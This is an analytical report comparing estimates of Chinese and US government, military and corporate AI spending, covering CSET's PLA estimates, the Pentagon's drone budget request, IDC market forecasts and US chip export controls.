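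Wang nevertheless rejects the conclusion that the policy has failed. Most investors can lose money while the industry grows. About 500 electric-vehicle companies started in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and tax breaks, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to make cars cheaply enough to win customers abroad, and in 2025 BYD sold 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the same pattern in technology policy generally: "many initiatives fail while some succeed, and the economy grows".

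AI shows some of the same signs. Competition among Chinese model developers cut the price of using their models in other companies' software, through an API, by more than 90 percent. The lower prices hurt the developers' investors but helped companies that wanted to use AI. Use of models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times as high as in all of 2024.

Beraja and colleagues offer some evidence that the funds choose reasonably well. AI companies with government investors increased their software output by about 500 percent, and those with private investors by about 400 percent, compared with companies that had neither. But the government-backed companies started with less output, and by 2023 the privately backed companies had much larger total output. Counts of software products also don't measure demand for them.

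Private investors seem to find the state's choices useful. Of the AI companies with both government and private investors, 71 percent got government money first, and private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested directly rather than through another fund. They may have trusted the officials' judgement or wanted to own companies with political protection. Beraja and colleagues conclude that more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the cost.

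Electric cars are also a favourable example. China spent about $142 billion supporting its chip industry between 2014 and 2023, 3.6 times what the United States committed, according to *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* in Tom's Hardware. The CSIS study behind those figures called the result a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge, though it found that the spending had given China more influence and power. Carmakers could learn by making millions of similar cars, but China's leading-edge chipmakers need machines that foreign governments will not let them buy.

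Frontier AI resembles advanced chips more than cars in this respect. A hundred developers can each improve a customer-service model and drive down its price, but if they share a fixed supply of good chips, none may have enough for a frontier training run. Wang's defence of the system is therefore convincing for spreading AI through the economy but much weaker for a race to AGI. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University doubts that even wider adoption is easy to achieve with state money. A government can build bridges and railways, he says in *The Race for Global Domination in AI*, but a company will adopt AI only if it makes sense "from a profit perspective".

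Wang also thinks American attempts to cut off China's investment money will have little effect, because Chinese AI companies have plenty of money and are short of customers. She suggests that other governments restrict access to their own markets if they want to slow these companies down.

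## Estimates of military AI spending

China does not publish what its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), spends on AI. Researchers at CSET have estimated it in two ways. Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated military research spending from a gap in the government's science accounts, and concluded that no more than about $2.7 billion of it went to AI in 2018. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) estimates from published contracts that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. Neither team could observe AI's share of the money directly, so both results depend heavily on the share they assumed.

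### The gap in the science budget

The gap is the 308.8 billion yuan that China's finance ministry left unexplained in its 2018 accounts, more than a third of all the science and technology spending it reported. In a 2014 paper, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had attributed a similar gap in the central government's 2011 accounts to defence agencies, and estimated that 57.5 percent of it paid for R&D. Acharya and Arnold adapted this method in three steps:

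- They assumed that the whole 308.8 billion yuan was military. They thought this highly unlikely, but they wanted an upper limit.
- They counted about 60 percent of it as R&D, which gives 185 billion yuan ($27 billion).
- They assumed that AI received between 1 and 10 percent of that, or $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion.

Acharya and Arnold gave the result "very low certainty". The upper limit falls quickly if less of the gap is military. Sun and Cao had studied only central government money, while the 2018 gap also includes local money. Acharya and Arnold put the central part of the gap at 88 billion yuan, less than the 106 billion that Sun and Cao found for 2011. Acharya and Arnold doubted that military research had shrunk, so they suspected that some of the local money was also military.

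Military R&D would have had to grow 17 percent a year from 2011 to reach 185 billion yuan, compared with 12.7 percent for the government R&D that China reported to the OECD.

| Assumption about military R&D in 2018 | Military R&D (billion yuan) | AI at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The whole gap is military | 185 | $2.7 billion |
| It grew as fast as reported government R&D | 140 | $2.0 billion |
| Only the central part of the gap is military | 53 | $0.8 billion |

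The 10 percent AI share could also be too low. Acharya and Arnold took it from their civilian calculation because they had no evidence that the military favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did. If the PLA spent 15 percent of its research money on AI, the estimate in the first row would rise from $2.7 billion to $4 billion. The lower figure is therefore an upper limit only if the AI share is no higher than 10 percent.

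If the same share of the 2025 science and technology budget of 1.24 trillion yuan were unexplained and the other assumptions still held, the upper limit would be about $3.9 billion.

### Counting published contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. The records covered items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. Contract awards accounted for 21,086 of the records, and 18,354 of those awards were public.

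The researchers looked for AI contracts by searching contract names for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

They then applied that 1.9 percent to the PLA's whole equipment budget. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. Equipment took 41 percent of the budget in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, and the same share in 2021 would be about $86 billion. This gives an estimate of $1.6 billion for AI.

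The estimate's weak point is that 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value, so a $1,300 alarm system counts as much as a combat drone. The 205 AI contracts with a published price totaled $49 million, an average of $240,000 each. If the other 138 had the same average price and the PLA bought at the same rate all year, published AI contracts would total about $125 million, less than a tenth of the estimate. The rest of the estimate comes from assuming that AI's share of spending on warships, aircraft and missiles matches its share of these mostly small contracts.

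Spending could be below the $1.6 billion that CSET calls a floor. If AI made up 0.5 percent of equipment spending by value, the total would be about $430 million. But roughly one in 20 public contracts awarded by the five main service branches involved AI, and applying that 5 percent share to equipment spending would give $4.3 billion.

Secret contracts are the main reason for thinking the true figure is higher. About a quarter of the records were marked confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues expect the most expensive AI projects to be classified. However, the $86 billion is meant to cover all equipment, including secret purchases, so secret contracts would raise the estimate only if AI's share of them is above 1.9 percent or if the PLA pays for them outside its official budget. The Pentagon says the official budget omits several large categories of military spending.

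Fedasiuk and colleagues combine their result with the earlier one to suggest spending of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The first number covers purchases of equipment and the second is an upper limit on research, so anyone who accepted both would have to add most of the two amounts together instead of treating them as the ends of a range.

### What newer records show

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 with a published value totaled $535.5 million. If the rest had the same average value, the total would be about $730 million, or a little under $400 million a year.

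That is about three times the rate implied by the 2020 sample, but McFaul and colleagues used far more keywords than the earlier study and had an OpenAI model check each notice. They also counted virtual-reality platforms, data collection and hardware that might only support AI.

Comparing the same months of each year within the dataset is safer. Awards rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million between May and December 2023 to $183.2 million in the same months of 2024. Published purchases were growing steadily, with no sign of a sudden national effort.

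*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA made to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to do the work. None was for a major weapons system, and many were probably trials. The PLA may never have bought some of what it asked for, so the value of the requests would be a poor measure of spending.

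China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), 7 percent more than in 2025, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). If equipment still receives 41 percent of the budget and AI receives 1.9 percent of equipment spending, China would spend $2.2 billion on military AI. The increase from $1.6 billion comes entirely from the larger defence budget, because the calculation keeps AI's share at its 2020 level. That share has probably grown, and each additional percentage point would add about $1.1 billion.

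### The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request

Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that Chinese and American military spending on AI was about equal in 2020. The analyses they cite put Pentagon spending on AI at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. But their Chinese figure includes autonomous systems, so it is better compared with the combined American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. By that measure, the United States was probably ahead.

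Analysts disagreed about how much the Pentagon was spending on AI, even though its budgets were public. Bloomberg Government counted $4 billion in research spending alone for the same year, at least three times the AI figure that Fedasiuk and colleagues cite.

The latest American numbers are far larger. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), up from $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that DAWG took over from Replicator, a 2023 programme to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap drones, and that Replicator had stalled by 2025. DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the total for drones and defences against them at $75 billion.

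Much of DAWG's 240-fold increase may come from existing work being placed under a new budget heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including operations, training and maintenance as well as purchases.

The Pentagon may also not get the money. Most of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June senators who oversee defence spending played down the chances of such a bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the bill the department would have to consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

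In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its defence bill. The bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. At least $9.4 billion of that is for missile defence, and some of the rest appears to be for munitions, so the bill is unlikely to cover DAWG's whole request.

| Figure | What it covers | Amount |
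|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 (Fedasiuk and colleagues) | Estimated purchases of AI and autonomous equipment | $1.6 billion |
| China, 2026 (same shares, new budget) | The same | $2.2 billion |
| United States, 2020 | AI, unmanned and autonomous systems | $2.5–4.8 billion |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | DAWG only | $0.2 billion |
| United States, fiscal 2027 request | Unmanned systems, including operations and training | Up to $54.6 billion |

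The American figure of $54.6 billion and the Chinese figure of $2.2 billion measure different things, so they don't show that the United States outspends China on military AI by 25 to one. The American figure is a request for whole drones, including their engines, radios and crew training, and people steer many of these drones by remote control. The Chinese figure is extrapolated from contracts with words such as "intelligent" in their names.

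China's spending on drones could be many times higher than its estimated spending on AI. According to The Decoder, the PLA displayed underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025. Published AI contracts would show little of their cost. Chinese engineers and drones also usually cost less than American ones. A fair comparison with the United States would need either a Chinese total for unmanned systems or an American total for the AI inside them.

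### Frontier models in military purchases

Frontier models account for very little of this spending. In the Chinese contracts from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, vehicles made up 35 percent of AI purchases by number, and intelligence and surveillance made up 18 percent. The PLA also bought software, including a system for sorting public opinion online.

Since then the PLA has begun asking for large language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". That August another unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Others wanted DeepSeek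 to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or produce propaganda.

These requests show that the PLA is interested in such models, but McFaul and Bresnick say the records cannot show how widely it uses them. Some of the models are well short of the frontier. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to support research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-70B.

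Other records also point to small projects. WireScreen, a data company, found Nvidia's A100 chip in 177 Chinese military procurement records. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's spokesperson responded to similar findings by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents show. Nvidia has an interest in playing down such sales, but its argument holds for training. A few dozen chips can run a useful model for a military unit but cannot train a frontier model. If the PLA is training frontier models, these records do not cover that work.

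In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts total at most $800 million, about 1.5 percent of the DAWG request. But use can grow much faster than spending. The number of AI users in the Pentagon rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year, according to SamSearch's *Pentagon Accelerates AI and Drone Programs with $54.6B Investment*. Many of them may be doing ordinary office work.

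Spending is an even worse guide to the PLA's use of these models. The Pentagon pays American companies for access to their best models, while a PLA unit can download an open-weight model for free and pay only for the chips and engineers to run it. Private developers such as DeepSeek have already paid for the training. If frontier AI gave one country a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, most of the money spent developing it might never have appeared in a defence budget.

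## The $2 billion to $9 billion range and the $26 billion figure

Another estimate puts Chinese public AI investment at $2 billion to $9 billion a year from 2024 and close to $26 billion in 2026. No study, budget document or news report appears to give these figures together or explain how they were calculated, so readers cannot tell which government bodies they cover or whether "investment" means research grants, shares in companies or data centres. The $2 billion to $9 billion range is reasonable as an estimate of civilian research spending, but $26 billion is far too high for that and closely matches a forecast of something else.

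### Possible origins of the range

The closest published match for the $2 billion to $9 billion range is Acharya and Arnold's total for civilian and military research in 2018, $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. The upper figure would normally round to $8 billion, but they also wrote that spending was at most "closer to 10 billion dollars", so someone summarising the study could have chosen $9 billion. In that case, the range would describe spending in 2018, six years before the date given for it.

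Figures like this are sometimes cited without their dates. *Brain-inspired computing* (2021), a paper calling for a plan to develop a new kind of computer, says China was investing up to $8 billion in civil and military AI but gives no year. It also puts the $8 billion next to $973 million of American funding, which covers only civil AI, so the United States looks further behind than it was.

Acharya and Arnold made a second estimate that fits the word "investment" better. In an appendix, they worked out how much guidance funds might have put into AI companies in 2018:

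- They picked 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI, strategic technologies or emerging technologies. The funds' targets added up to $628 billion.
- Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 probably had at most $209 billion.
- If they invested a fifth of their capital each year, as the Big Fund for computer chips did, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018.
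- If AI's share of that money was about twice its share of the research programmes, AI companies received $2 billion to $8 billion.

Acharya and Arnold chose generous assumptions and suspected the real sum was smaller. Most guidance funds invest more slowly than the Big Fund, and several of the 48 had just opened. Colvin and colleagues put their upper limit for guidance-fund investment in 2018 at $6 billion.

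The two CSET ranges, one for research and one for share purchases, are almost the same and add up to roughly $4 billion to $16 billion for 2018. A range of $2 billion to $9 billion could therefore describe either kind of spending, but its upper end would be too low for both combined.

### A market forecast of $26 billion

The $26 billion figure has a closer match in a forecast by the market research firm IDC. In October 2022, IDC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) forecast that AI spending in China would reach $26.69 billion in 2026. Six months later, IDC had lowered the forecast to $26.44 billion, according to Xinhua's *China’s AI market to top US$26 bln in 2026* (2023). Both the amount and the year fit, though nobody seems to have documented a link between the forecast and the $26 billion figure.

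IDC forecast what all buyers in China would spend, including banks, factories and hospitals. It expected local governments to spend $2.51 billion in 2026 and the central government $1.37 billion, for a total of $3.88 billion, or about 15 percent of the market. Beraja and colleagues' estimate of government AI purchases, $5.6 billion a year, is higher than that total but far below $26 billion.

Counting state-owned banks and telecoms operators as public buyers would raise the total, but probably not to $26 billion. IDC expected the four largest customer groups (professional services, government, finance and telecoms) to account for more than 60 percent of spending, or over $16 billion. Reaching $26 billion would require counting nearly every buyer in the country as part of the state.

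The forecast is easy to misread as Chinese government spending, because IDC called the total "China's AI investment". Wodecki (2022), in *China set to more than double AI spending by 2026*, used similar wording: "China is expected to more than double its investment in AI".

If someone compared a CSET range for government spending with IDC's forecast for the whole market, most of the apparent increase would come from the fact that the two figures cover different spending. IDC's own figures rise much more slowly. It expected the Chinese market to grow from $14.75 billion in 2023 to $26.44 billion in 2026, or about 21 percent a year. Its growth rates imply that spending by government buyers alone would rise from about $2.6 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2026.

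The forecast is also out of date, since IDC published it weeks before the release of ChatGPT. BizTechReports' *Asia/Pacific AI and GenAI Spending to Reach $370 Billion by 2029* (2026) reports that in April 2026 IDC put AI spending across Asia and the Pacific at $73 billion in 2024, growing by 38.4 percent a year. That implies about $140 billion in 2026. China, which has the region's largest economy, would need about 19 percent of that market to pass $26.69 billion. So $26 billion is probably too low an estimate of all AI spending in China, as well as too high an estimate of government research spending.

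### Scaling up the 2018 estimate

The range can be tested against Acharya and Arnold's estimate that AI received between 2.7 and 9.0 percent of the government's civilian R&D spending in 2018. If AI's share has not changed, and R&D spending has grown as fast as the whole science and technology budget, AI spending has grown at the same rate.

The budget totals for 2018 and 2025 are comparable in coverage because each is the science and technology line of China's national general public budget, which combines central and local spending. The only difference is that the 2018 total of 832.7 billion yuan is actual spending, while the 2025 total of 1,246.4 billion, which Zhu (2025) reported in China Youth Daily, is planned spending.

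China's public spending on science and technology in 2025 was less than planned. It totaled 1,206.2 billion yuan, 4.8 percent more than in 2024, according to Liu (2026), in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*. Scaling by budgeted spending gives an estimate of $2.5 billion to $8.1 billion for civilian AI research in 2025, and scaling by actual spending gives $2.4 billion to $7.9 billion. Both fit within the range of $2 billion to $9 billion.

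There is no equally good total for 2026. The finance ministry does not publish national targets for each category of spending, according to MERICS's *China’s 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026), although Zhu's article included one for 2025. The ministry does publish a target for the central government, which planned to spend 426.42 billion yuan on science and technology in 2026, 10 percent more than the year before (Chen, *China’s Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*, 2026). But the central government supplies only about a third of the national total.

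National science spending was 8 percent higher in January and February 2026 than a year earlier, MERICS reports. Over the first four months, however, it was 1.8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Liu (2026), in *前四个月我国科学技术支出2901亿元*. Governments spent 290.1 billion yuan in those four months, less than a quarter of the previous year's total, so full-year spending could still rise or fall.

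The table therefore gives three possibilities for 2026. It uses 6.9 yuan to the dollar for 2018, 7.2 for 2024 and 2025, and 6.9 for 2026, because the yuan has risen again. At 7.2, the 2026 dollar figures would be about 4 percent lower.

| Year and assumption | Science and technology spending (billion yuan) | Civilian AI R&D at the 2018 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, actual | 832.7 | $1.7–5.7 billion |
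| 2024, actual | 1,151 | $2.3–7.5 billion |
| 2025, budgeted | 1,246.4 | $2.5–8.1 billion |
| 2025, actual | 1,206.2 | $2.4–7.9 billion |
| 2026, if the fall of 1.8% lasts all year | 1,185 | $2.4–8.1 billion |
| 2026, if central spending meets its target and local spending is flat | 1,245 | $2.6–8.5 billion |
| 2026, if all science spending rises 10% | 1,327 | $2.7–9.0 billion |

The most optimistic case for 2026 reaches $9.0 billion, which is also the top of the unexplained $2 billion to $9 billion range. The calculation supports that range for civilian research spending in each year from 2024 to 2026, but not a jump in 2026.

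A larger science budget may not mean more AI research. In the central budget for 2026, basic research rises 16.3 percent to 116.9 billion yuan, while applied research falls 13.3 percent to 156.9 billion. Acharya and Arnold found that AI received a much larger share of applied research than of basic research. If those shares stayed the same, AI funding from these two categories would fall by about 9 percent, even though the budget as a whole is growing by 10 percent.

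This fall may be temporary. The finance ministry told reporters that spending on applied research was unusually high in 2025, the last year of a five-year plan, and that officials were still settling some projects for the new plan. The rest of the central science budget grows by about 46 billion yuan, and some of that could also pay for AI.

### How far the range could be wrong

The assumption that AI's share has stayed the same since 2018 is the weakest part of the test. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and AI Plus all came later, and AI's share of the National Natural Science Foundation's money has grown by between a tenth and a half. If AI's share of all government research had grown by half, the result for 2025 would be $3.7 billion to $12.2 billion.

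A stricter definition lowers the estimate. With the AI shares that Colvin and colleagues found in the programmes they examined, the same calculation gives only about $0.7 billion for 2025. They reject such extrapolation, but the result shows that $2 billion is not a safe minimum.

Under the assumptions used for 2018, military research could add as much as $3.9 billion, raising the upper limit for all government AI research to about $12 billion. So if the range of $2 billion to $9 billion is meant to include military research, its upper end is somewhat low.

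The general public budget also leaves out some government spending. In 2025 the central government issued 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds, which it accounts for in a separate budget. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), 800 billion yuan of this funded more than 1,400 projects for "major national strategies" and security in key areas. The ministry does not say how many of these projects involved AI. The scaled estimate would omit any laboratory or computing centre paid for with these bonds.

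### From $9 billion to $26 billion in two years

Public AI spending would have to grow by 70 percent a year to go from $9 billion in 2024 to $26 billion in 2026, or by about 260 percent a year if it started from $2 billion. National science spending grew by an average of 5.7 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance. At that rate, AI spending would take 19 years to grow from $9 billion to $26 billion.

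The $26 billion total is also too large for the budget it would have to come from. If civilian R&D grew in line with the science budget, it was about $91 billion in 2025, and $26 billion is 29 percent of that. In the best case for 2026, the share would still be 26 percent. AI's share in 2018 was only 9 percent, even by Acharya and Arnold's generous count. At 6.9 yuan to the dollar, $26 billion is 179 billion yuan, more than the central government planned to spend on applied research in all fields combined.

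The extra money would be hard to find too. Raising AI spending from $9 billion to $26 billion would take about 115 billion more yuan a year. If the central government meets its 2026 target and local spending stays flat, science spending in all fields will have grown by only 94 billion yuan since 2024, so other fields would have to lose money. With 10 percent growth in 2026, the increase since 2024 would be 176 billion yuan, and AI would take about two-thirds of it.

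MERICS doubts that the government can afford large increases for long. Debt interest already takes almost a fifth of the central budget, and national interest payments rose 22 percent in the first two months of 2026.

A government alarmed about falling behind could still move research money quickly. Officials could also reach a much higher figure by relabelling existing work as AI research, but that would not mean China was doing three times as much of it.

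### Wider definitions that reach $26 billion

Public spending could reach about $26 billion if guidance funds are counted. Beraja and colleagues' total allows for these funds to have invested an average of at most $18.4 billion a year in AI companies. Adding that maximum to the highest estimate for civilian research in 2025 gives $26.5 billion, though some of that money comes from the funds' private partners.

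Data centres alone could take the total past $26 billion, without counting research or shares. The Bank of America forecast reported by Tech Wire Asia put government funding for AI construction and equipment at $56 billion in 2025. The draft building plan that Bloomberg described in June 2026 averages $59 billion a year, so spending would exceed $26 billion a year even if China carried out only 45% of it.

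But a wider definition also raises the figure for 2024. If the government paid the same share of China's AI capital expenditure that year as Bank of America forecast for 2025, it spent about $37 billion, four times the top of the range. If guidance funds were still investing at that average rate, they alone would have invested $18.4 billion.

The $2 billion to $9 billion range and the $26 billion figure probably measure different things. Both could be right under one definition only if the state had barely begun to pay for data centres in 2024 and then increased that spending very fast. Bloomberg's account of the draft plan makes such an increase conceivable after 2026, but planners were still working on the plan in June, so it cannot explain much of the spending in 2026.

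### US federal spending on the closest definition

The best American comparison for the Chinese research estimates is the federal request for civilian AI research for fiscal year 2020. It came to $973.5 million, including AI work in other computing programmes. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, announced it in September 2019 as "nearly $1 billion".

Adding the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research that year brings the U.S. total to about $5 billion, near the middle of Acharya and Arnold's range for all Chinese government AI research in 2018. These totals support their conclusion that China was probably not "dramatically outspending" the United States.

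A newer American total is less reliable. Meta-Guide's *China’s Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* puts all unclassified federal AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, but gives no source. The word "unclassified" suggests that the total includes some Pentagon research. The same article lists China's national AI fund at 600 billion yuan instead of 60 billion, so its other numbers need checking.

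The $3.3 billion American figure excludes the states, so the fairest comparison is with China's central government alone. China's central government spent about 100 billion yuan on basic research and 181 billion on applied research in 2025, judging by the growth rates that Chen reports. At the 2018 shares, AI's part of this was $0.9 billion to $2.9 billion. That is probably somewhat low, because it leaves out experimental development and any money the central government passed to provinces. Still, if $3.3 billion is roughly right, it suggests that the US federal government spends at least as much on AI research as China's central government does, and that China is ahead only if its provinces and cities spend heavily.

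The final table puts each of the main Chinese estimates beside the closest American figure. "None" means no federal figure has a similar definition. In the United States, companies and investors pay for most of what the rows on funds and data centres cover.

| Year | Source and method | What it counts | Annual value | Closest US federal figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Colvin and colleagues: lists of projects | Civilian research mainly about AI in three national programmes | At least $0.14 billion | $0.65 billion (2020 request) |
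| 2018 | Acharya and Arnold: AI shares of sample programmes, applied to the research budget | Civilian R&D, central and local | $1.7–5.7 billion | $0.97 billion (2020 request) |
| 2018 | The same, with a rough allowance for the military | Civilian and military R&D | $2.0–8.4 billion | About $5 billion (2020 plans) |
| 2018 | Acharya and Arnold: fund targets, reduced in steps | Guidance-fund investment in AI companies | $2–8 billion | None |
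| 2020 | General Jamieson: no published method | "AI systems", probably including private buyers | At least $70 billion | None |
| 2020 | Fedasiuk and colleagues: AI's share of published contracts, applied to the equipment budget | Military AI and autonomous equipment | $1.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion (2020) |
| 2000–2023 | Beraja and colleagues: company registrations | Guidance-fund investment in companies linked to AI or automation | $7.8–18.4 billion | None |
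| From 2024 | Unknown | "Public AI investment", undefined | $2–9 billion | None |
| 2025 | 2018 shares, scaled to science spending | Civilian R&D, central and local | $2.4–8.1 billion | $3.3 billion (2025, unsourced; may include defence) |
| 2025 | 2018 shares, applied to central research spending | Central civilian basic and applied research | $0.9–2.9 billion | The same $3.3 billion |
| 2025 | Bank of America forecast | "Government" capital expenditure on AI | Up to $56 billion | None |
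| 2026 | 2018 shares, scaled to possible science spending | Civilian R&D, central and local | $2.4–9.0 billion | None |
| 2026 | Fedasiuk and colleagues' shares, applied to the new defence budget | Military AI and autonomous equipment | $2.2 billion | None |
| 2026 | Capital of three national funds, averaged over ten years | Investment in AI, with none or all of the chip money | $1.2–5.4 billion | None |
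| 2026 | IDC: market forecast from 2022 | AI purchases by central and local government | $3.9 billion | None |
| 2026 | IDC: market forecasts from 2022 and 2023 | AI purchases by all buyers in China | $26.4–26.7 billion | None |
| 2026 | Unknown | "Public AI investment", undefined | Close to $26 billion | None |
| 2026–2030 | Bloomberg: draft five-year plan, averaged | Data centres, mostly paid for by the state | $59 billion | None |

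## Company spending, chips and export controls

Governments pay for only a small part of frontier AI. Between 2013 and 2024, the United States awarded about $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 alone, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones. If that 23-to-one ratio measured the two countries' efforts, it would hardly matter whether the Chinese state spent $2 billion or $9 billion on research.

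### What the investment figures leave out

The ratio of US to Chinese private investment exaggerates the gap in company spending on AI, because private investment counts only money from outsiders and leaves out what a company spends from its own profits. Alibaba, for example, funds Qwen partly with profits from its shopping business. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, so it added nothing to China's total for 2025. Its first funding round raised 60 percent as much as that total.

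The Chinese total also leaves out much state investment, as ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* notes. Adding $18.4 billion, the highest annual average for guidance funds consistent with Beraja and colleagues' data, would raise the total to $30.8 billion. That is still a ninth of the American figure, and it counts some money twice if state funds took part in private funding rounds.

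The American figure has the same gap, since Google pays for Gemini largely from advertising. Capital expenditure is a better guide for the biggest companies. The next table shows what three of them spent in 2025 and the 2026 spending plans they gave investors at the start of that year.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | About $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
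| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |
| **Total** | **About $290 billion** | **$490–520 billion** |

Microsoft spent another $88 billion in its financial year ending June 2025. Not all of the companies' spending was for AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses.

Chinese companies spent far less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The yearly average is about what Meta spent in one quarter of 2025. ByteDance is privately held and publishes no accounts, so totals for the industry are forecasts. Bank of America expected the big internet companies to spend at most $24 billion in 2025, while Zhang Yu's team made a forecast of $68 billion that included the telecoms operators.

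Public money matters more in China because private money is scarcer there. Bank of America forecast that government sources would supply more than half of China's AI capital expenditure. But its forecast for public and private spending combined was at most $98 billion, a third of what the three American companies spent. For 2026, the three companies planned to spend about $500 billion, compared with an average of $118 billion a year from all investors in the Chinese planning agency's projection for computing networks. The Chinese state can narrow this gap, but closing it would take several times more public money than any estimate suggests.

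American spending announcements warrant the same caution as Chinese fund targets. According to Stanford HAI, the companies behind Stargate, a data-centre venture that includes OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

A dollar also buys different amounts of compute in the two countries. Land, labour and equipment are often cheaper in China, but a Chinese company cannot legally buy the best American chips. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been.

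### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main test is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

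Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them. US export controls still apply, because the foreign direct product rule extends US law to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* widened this rule in December 2024. Other controls cover chipmaking machines and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

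Chips that need an export licence can still be exported if officials approve the application. Officials refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each one under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore loosen the controls a great deal by switching from the first policy to the second, without changing which chips need a licence.

### From the H800 to the H200

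The original October 2022 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and goods for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits because it had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek used the H800 to build V3 and R1, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). In October 2023 BIS changed its test so that the H800 needed a licence too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.

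President Trump's administration stopped sales of H20 chips to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from President Biden's last days in office to require licenses for advanced chip exports worldwide and control exports of some closed models' parameters.

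The biggest loosening came in January 2026, when BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets an upper limit of 21,000 TPP and attaches several conditions:

- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
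- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

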